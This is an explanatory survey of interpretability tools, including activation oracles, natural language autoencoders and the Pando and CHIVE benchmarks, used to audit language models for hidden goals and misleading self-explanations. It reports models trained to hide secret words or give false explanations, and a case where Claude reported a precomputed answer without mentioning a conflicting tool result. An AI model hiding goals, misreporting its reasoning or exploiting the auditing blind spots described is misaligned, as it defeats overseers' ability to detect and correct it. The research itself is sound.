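An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced the design in 2024, and Karvonen and colleagues extended it in 2025. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under examination, called the target, with a small set of extra trained weights. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how it works:

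1. Run the target on a prompt and save its activations at one layer, for example at the last ten tokens.
2. Give the oracle a prompt that contains one placeholder per saved activation and ends with a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. At an early layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

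The addition in step 3 is

new r = r + s × ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

where h is the saved activation, r is the oracle's own activation, ‖r‖ is the length of r, and s sets the strength and is normally 1. The formula keeps only the direction of h and rescales it to a size that the oracle can handle.

Training the oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. For example, they can instruct the target to talk about quantum mechanics, save activations from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to describe what the target is doing. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, which also included yes/no questions and tasks where the oracle guessed the words around a saved activation. An auditor usually wants to ask about something nobody knows yet, such as a hidden goal, so the oracle is only useful if its training carries over to new kinds of questions.

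In a common test of this, researchers train a target model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle receives the target's activations but not its text. With 20 possible words, an oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested named the right word in 22–43% of their free-text answers, so they clearly got some information from the activations, but most of their answers were still wrong.

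An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewording raised or lowered the scores of the team's own trained oracles by about 10%. When asked about a model's response to a request on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without finding any evidence of this in the activation.

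### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026, and a researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at a similar one. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

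loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation exactly. At 0.7, its squared error is 30% of what the average would produce.

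An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a late layer as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE is about 0.3–0.4.

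The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. Training makes the high-scoring explanations more likely and also trains the reconstructor to work better with the explanations it receives. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from moving too far from its warm-start version. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

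Training the verbaliser takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71. Reading activations is also slow, because the verbaliser generates up to about 500 tokens for each one.

The explanations generally became more informative as the FVE rose, although some gains were small. On one test of whether explanations revealed known properties of a text, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

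### Why accurate reconstruction does not require true text

The loss compares two activations but doesn't measure whether the text between them is accurate. Suppose the loan model's verbaliser describes h1 correctly but writes "the applicant owns a boat" whenever h2 is 1 and "the applicant has no boat" whenever h2 is 0. A reconstructor that has learned this convention recovers both numbers exactly, so the FVE is 1, even though h2 stores the postcode group and the model has no information about boats.

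Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. Chalnev's results, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), are consistent with this. His explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

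The text doesn't have to be readable either. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check whether their finished NLAs were passing information in a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the test can't detect a false statement that the reconstructor has learned to use, such as "the applicant owns a boat", because its meaning would also survive paraphrase and translation.

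If the explanations tend to be true, that must therefore come largely from the warm start and the verbaliser's existing knowledge of language. The warm-start summaries are guesses, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. In July 2026, Zhang and Turner tested different warm starts and found that they led to similar reconstruction accuracy, even though some produced more plausible explanations than others.

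### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

An intervention can test whether an explanation is related to the target model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

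Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and they added the difference between these to the model's activation at the line break as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

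Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector might have made the model more likely to say "mouse" without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't replace any numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

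These results support trusting the main theme of an explanation, but the details need separate checking. The explanation that correctly pointed to "rabbit" also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. They checked this advice on ordinary texts. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. In general, broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. Deleting a true claim also worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy for a reader to use it to judge whether a particular claim was true.

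All of these checks test claims about what the text says, which researchers can look up. Nobody has shown that the same rules work for claims about what the model is thinking, and a claim can be wrong even if it is repeated.

### Useful explanations full of unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often NLAs confabulate, meaning that they write claims the source text contradicts or does not support. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges, each of which received only what it needed for its task:

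- The usefulness judge received the explanation without the source text and answered questions about the text's topic, tense or sentiment. It also had to choose the text's real continuation from ten options and predict whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
- The support judge received both the explanation and the text up to the point where the activation came from. It split the explanation into separate claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
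- The writing judge received only the explanation and counted unclear wording, internal contradictions and needless repetition.

The table gives the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Target model | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
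| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can confabulate often and still be very useful, because a wrong detail of the right kind carries information. One text stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text gives a man's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the correct one.

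To find out whether explanations contained more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" They compared the judge's probability for the correct answer when it had the right explanation with its probability when it had the explanation of the other text:

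separation = log [ p(correct answer, right explanation) / p(correct answer, other explanation) ]

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models with Anthropic's recipe. During reinforcement learning, the separation rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. At the start, the right explanation made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the other explanation did, and by the end it made it 3 to 11 times as probable. Most of this rise came from the other explanation becoming more misleading, and the rest came from the right explanation becoming more helpful.

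Confabulation rose along with reconstruction quality in all three models, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. The confabulation index gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects, so it doesn't measure confabulation alone. The correlations also don't show that either quantity causes the other, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

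Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They used different target models and a different judge, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

### The four-direction example and Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues also show that the standard loss can fail to reward a true and informative explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four arrows of length 1, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor must answer with a single arrow of length 1. The correct explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities.

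If it answers "right", its squared error is 0 when the arrow really points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the errors for right, left, up and down are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other answer does better in either case. The general formula for the lowest possible loss is

lowest loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Both averages are zero here, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for "horizontal", even though it halved the number of possibilities.

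Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the explanation. The blurred copy is

x = a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

and the reconstructor has to work out which part is noise. Suppose the true arrow points right and the blurred copy, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.5), with b/a = 0.6. On this evidence alone, the arrow has a 51% chance of pointing right and a 44% chance of pointing up. The best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is 0.44. Adding the explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down and raises the probability of right to about 96%. The best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), and the error falls below 0.01. The verbaliser now gets a reward for a true statement that the standard loss ignored.

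Flow-NLA adds up the errors over many levels of noise. Most of the useful signal comes from the intermediate levels. With almost no noise, the blurred copy already reveals the answer, so the explanation makes no difference. When there is only noise, the problem is the same as in the standard method.

| Target model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct answers about the text | Writing defects per explanation |
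|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard NLA | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard NLA | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims and writing defects in all three models with little change in usefulness, but well over half of its claims still lacked support. It mainly kept confabulation from growing during reinforcement learning. With the standard method, confabulation grew by at most 11 percentage points, so most of the unsupported claims were already there after the warm start. Better warm-start data might therefore help more than a better loss. Lek and colleagues note that they ran the two methods somewhat differently, which makes it hard to credit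 the new loss with the whole improvement.

### A claim can be missing from the text and still be true of the model

The support judge compared claims with the source text, and Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation and predictions of later text from the score. A rate of 76–93% therefore doesn't mean that this share of what an NLA reports about a model's internal state is false. The most valuable claims may be those that don't appear in the text.

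*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models altered to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, but they still stated the secret word at 14–27% of positions. These explanations are correct, but a judge comparing them with a text that never mentions the word would find no support for them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA. This recovered the secret word for most of the models tested.

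In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations for one such prompt referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

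Still, nobody has measured how often an NLA's claims about a model's thoughts are true, and anyone who defends those claims by citing the lack of a reference text has to accept this. An NLA that invents a quotation may also invent a motive, but a reader can look up only the quotation.

### When the reader only recovers the prompt

An explanation that matches the source text can still reveal nothing about how the model processed it. Activations contain a lot of information about the words the model has just read, so an oracle can infer the prompt from them and base its answer on that. Researchers call this text inversion. If an oracle's output correctly identifies chemistry as the topic a model is writing about, an auditor who already has the prompt learns nothing from it.

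NLA explanations sometimes quote the prompt word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA cannot copy everything, because its explanations are shorter than many of the texts it trains on.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to train oracles that do more than recover text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a model's chain of thought and asked it to split the text in two and write a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Training on these questions produced the largest single improvement in their oracle, which also became less vague.

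Bauer and colleagues also compared an oracle with a black-box alternative. When Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for explaining why using only the last activation. With the last 50 activations it scored 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when asked the same question with the full text. But they say that in many settings a person could get the same insight by reading the chain of thought.

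*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion deliberately. Its method, AVPO, rebuilds the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. When an answer is wrong, the auditor can see whether the mistake was already in the rebuilt text. On short texts, AVPO beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about general meaning and 9.3 points on details, but its output became more repetitive. Its training also rewards recovering the input text, so it is poorly suited to finding what the model represents but the text doesn't contain.

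### How confident an oracle should be

An oracle's errors would matter less if its confidence showed which answers were reliable. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table shows the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| How the auditor gets the confidence | What it requires | AUROC across four oracles |
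|---|---|---|
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | Nothing extra | 0.40–0.53 |
| Measure how strongly it favours the label "very high" over four others | Output probabilities | 0.64–0.81 |
| Read the probability it gave its answer | Output probabilities | 0.67–0.91 |
| Ask 20 times and count how often the commonest answer appears | 20 answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Score each possible answer directly | Output probabilities and a list of possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |

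The oracles' written confidence scores were useless. One oracle gave 100 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. Scoring a list of possible words worked best and also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Almost all the wrong free-text answers were generic words, such as "secret" or "password", that weren't on the list. However, an auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't have such a list.

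Repeated sampling is the most practical choice in that case. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle the same question ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four in five cases.

### Blind spots

An oracle can also consistently miss the very thing an auditor is looking for. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models with secret words. One might expect an oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" to be especially good at finding "leaf" in it. The opposite happened. For models that had trained only on the secret-word game and still gave hints, the results were:

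| Which model's activations the oracle trained on | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

A linear probe could still find the secret word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the information had not been lost. Removing some of the oracle's extra weights in its middle layers also made the word more likely again. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on one of the words tended to miss that word. The oracle probably learned to ignore its secret word because the word was present in all the activations during training but irrelevant to the answers.

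Repeated sampling might not reveal this problem, because these oracles were often confident in a wrong word. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment used only five words and one base model. Still, the result gives auditors a good reason not to rely only on an oracle trained on the suspect model, and not to treat its failure to report a secret as evidence that there is none. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audit a model, they start the NLA from that same model, so it would be worth testing whether NLAs develop similar blind spots.

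### Using the text as a lead

Anthropic's public introduction to the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes NLAs as a tool that "does speak for itself", unlike SAEs and attribution graphs. It also warns that the explanations can be wrong and says Anthropic tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, make NLAs available through a website and also warn users about confabulation.

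Readers can easily forget this warning. They can see that an SAE feature with a vague label needs more work, but a verbaliser's paragraph stating that the model is trying to deceive its user looks like a finding, even if half of the details have no basis in the activation. The paragraph is also hard to check, because nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence.

The case for using NLAs to form hypotheses is much stronger. They may point to something no one would have thought to ask about, like the Russian translations, and a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. Anthropic also reports that NLAs helped automated auditors find a hidden motive in a deliberately misaligned model, though the auditors succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts without access to the model's training data.

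In another of Anthropic's cases, further analysis supported only part of what the NLA's explanations suggested. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand, and they also referred to deception. An attribution graph confirmed that an answer calculated earlier had outweighed the tool's result, but it did not confirm that Claude intended to deceive. The references to deception appeared only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead the user.

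## Does inside access help predict what a model will do?

Anyone who can run a model can check a prediction about its behaviour, even though there is no known correct answer against which to check an NLA's description of the model's hidden thoughts. Researchers can therefore score a heatmap, an attribution graph and a paragraph of text on the same measure, how well each helps predict behaviour, without knowing how the model works.

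*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses two measures to score counterfactual simulation, in which a reader uses an explanation to predict how the model will respond to a changed input. Precision is how well the reader's predictions match the model's behaviour, and generality is how far the explanation applies to other inputs. The Shapley chart for the approved applicant does badly because it fits three different rules, whereas the sentence "the lender requires both facts" lets the reader predict the model's decision in all eight cases.

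A reader may also predict correctly from general knowledge and ignore the explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out. Researchers therefore usually have the same reader make predictions with and without the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An explanation may greatly improve predictions of a model's answers while containing little information about that particular model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how three small language models would answer a new question about a passage, given an explanation of their answer to an earlier question. Chains of thought raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, and naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17. Attributions that another model had rewritten as fluent prose raised it by only about 2 points, so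 fluency did not account for the larger gains. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama, but they also raised it by 18 points on average when it was predicting the other two models. Most of the gain must have come from information about the passage and the questions, which applied to any model.

### When a good question would have worked as well

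Tests of white-box tools have a similar problem. Suppose an auditor uses activations to discover a model's secret rule. If the model would have stated the rule when asked, the tool deserves no credit for the discovery. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on how much a tool can add once the auditor has questioned the model:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √[ ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) ]

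D is the set of inputs and answers the auditor has seen, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes/no answer to it. A is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach using the information in brackets. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

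The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so a tool can help only by shifting the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits the average shift by the amount of new information the tool gives about the answer. Complete uncertainty about a yes/no answer is 0.69 nats, the unit of information used here. If the tool removes 0.02 nats of uncertainty, the best possible accuracy rises by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. If the tool reveals nothing new about the answer, the best possible accuracy does not rise, however detailed the tool's output is.

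Suppose an auditor of the loan model has seen one approval (inputs 1, 1, 0) and one refusal (inputs 1, 0, 1). Either the missing repaid loan or the postcode could explain the refusal. The auditor could tell from the weights that the postcode has no effect, so the missing repaid loan must be the reason. If the model had already output an accurate description of its whole rule, the auditor would learn nothing more about its decisions from the weights.

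The zero on the left means that extra information cannot hurt an ideal predictor. Real predictors can misread a tool's output or give it too much weight, so their accuracy can fall.

### Pando's 720 models with hidden rules

To control for this confound, Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark called Pando, published in April 2026. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to make yes/no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields, such as price, colour and condition. Each copy follows its own randomly chosen decision tree, whose depth is the number of fields it uses, from one to four.

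A third of the models learned to explain their real rule after answering, and another third were not trained to explain themselves. The rest learned to give a false explanation that cites only irrelevant fields. For example, a model that decides by the level of oversight, logging and risk might cite the user's authorisation and trust score instead.

The test works as follows:

1. Pick ten of 100 inputs at random and record the model's answers.
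2. Give these ten examples to GPT-5.1, with at most one extra source of information about the same inputs.
3. Ask GPT-5.1 to write down the decision rule.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply this rule to the other 90 inputs, and count how often it matches the model.

For the black-box alternative, Zhong and colleagues prefilled the reply with the model's answer and the word "because". The table shows average accuracy, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

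| Extra information | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves honestly, prefilling did at least as well as any white-box tool, though its lead over RelP was small enough to be due to chance. When the explanations were absent or misleading, RelP was the most accurate, beating the ten examples alone by about 4 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any of the three settings.

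The predictor that received RelP scores did not receive the model's explanation, so the table shows which source is better alone. It does not measure how much a tool adds to an explanation, which is what the bound concerns.

A simple program without inside access did almost as well as RelP in one setting. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It scored 78.5% on the models with misleading explanations, against 78.7% for RelP. The program had an advantage because it was built to look for decision trees, and an auditor normally wouldn't know that the rule was one. Even so, its score shows that the benefit of inside access was modest.

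RelP was much better at identifying the relevant fields than at predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues measured field identification with F1, which falls when a predicted rule omits relevant fields or includes irrelevant ones. F1 was 61.6% without explanations and 78.4% with RelP. But a tree of depth four has 15 decision points, and ten examples are too few to work out the cut-off at each one. At that depth, RelP's accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for the examples alone. Its advantage was largest, at about 10 points, with only three examples.

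### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

Zhong and colleagues then examined what determined each tool's scores. They used 80 of the car-buying models and five fields with two possible values each. For every field, they calculated how much of the variation in a tool's scores came from which field it was, from the field's value, and from whether the model's rule used the field.

| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
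|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features that are active here but rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP's scores depended mostly on whether the model used a field, while the logit lens scores depended far more on which field it was. An SAE feature for BMW cars activates when the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. Unit h2 in the loan model has the same problem.

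The SAE result also depends on labels, because Zhong and colleagues counted a feature towards a field only if its label mentioned that field. The SAEs came from the original Gemma model, so they may have lacked features for the new rules. Mixing ordinary text into the models' training might have kept them closer to the original, but it didn't help. The analysis did not cover circuit tracing, which is supposed to show what a model uses. The circuit-tracing graphs were so large that the team had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 may have struggled to read what was left.

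Other work also suggests that information predicts behaviour best when the model uses it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly after they changed irrelevant details of a task. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits. They found the part of the activations that determines the answer in cases the model gets right. For a new question, they copied the value of this part into the model's runs on known questions and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If so, the model was probably still using the method that had worked before.

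On ordinary questions, this method was not consistently better than output probabilities or probes. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for either alternative. It was the best method on eight of ten such tests. To use it, researchers need a good idea of how the model solves the task. It had no advantage on ordinary multiple-choice questions covering mixed subjects, where researchers know little about how the model solves them.

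Probes can also predict an answer before the model has written it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) applied probes to a model's activations during its reasoning to predict whether its final reply would be aligned. The F1 score rose from 50 out of 100 with none of the reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. The predictions became reliable after about half of the reasoning.

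### An automated search for a better tool

To see whether using internals better would raise the scores, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the predictor. It started from a combination of prefilling and plain gradients and tested 78 versions, at a cost of about $600.

The final version scored 82.7% on the car-buying models, against 80.7% for RelP. On the models with misleading explanations, it scored 79.5% against 78.7%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The improvements came from switching to RelP, suggesting simple candidate rules and telling GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example. More than 45 other attempts, including SAE features, attention weights and probes, led to nothing useful.

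The tools did not cause all of the remaining errors. In one case, the rule used a car's drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and RelP correctly ranked these three fields highest. GPT-5.1 left out horsepower because its instructions were to start with a simple rule, and its simpler rule was right for only 75% of the other inputs.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This warning is reasonable, but Pando is harder than a real audit in at least one respect, because its inputs are random. A real auditor could change one field at a time, which might reveal the rule without any tool. Real models are much larger, though, and their reasons rarely correspond to a few named fields. Results from models with planted behaviour can also depend heavily on how researchers trained the models.

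### Explaining real mistakes by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 replies to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt.
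3. Have an investigator agent, a language model equipped with tools for examining another model, edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, it collects 30 new replies and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge model check whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation examined a mistake Gemma-3-27B made about a user's script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies.

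When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 replies. When they were named "upper" and "lower", it still occurred in about 57% of replies. Adding a comment that correctly explained what the parameters did left the error rate at 73%. The names had apparently led Gemma to expect a range between a minimum and a maximum. The investigator established this from inputs and outputs alone. A complete investigation typically costs one or two dollars.

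### Three tools that added nothing to the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of these edits to test white-box tools. A predictor model reads the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less.

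The predictor could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

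No tool improved any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on or off. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but neither made a difference. These negative results are more convincing because Karvonen also led the 2025 work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors helped develop NLAs.

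The tools' output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 edits that had changed the behaviour. The NLA's output contained an explicit causal link for three of them, or 0.6%. Running the NLA on every token raised this to 1.2%. Its output contained weaker hints for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that had no effect. Adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

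With the NLA, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. Predictors may have treated the absence of a link in the NLA's output as evidence that no link existed.

An NLA can also suggest a plausible but wrong cause. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user had not named a channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these descriptions, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would not affect the behaviour. Changing it eliminated the behaviour, as the predictor had correctly predicted from the transcript alone.

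### Guessing the cause without a tool

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether auditors need NLAs to suggest hypotheses. They used four cases from the original NLA paper, including the replies in Russian and the tool that returned 492. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which both predate the NLA paper, and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts.

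This weakens the claim that nobody would have thought of these causes without an NLA. However, Karvonen and colleagues wrote the descriptions after reading the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An NLA could also help an auditor choose which guess to check first or notice odd behaviour in a large collection of transcripts, but this test measures neither.

### Does a model have inside knowledge of itself?

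A model might be able to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have this privileged self-knowledge and that their explanations reveal some of it.

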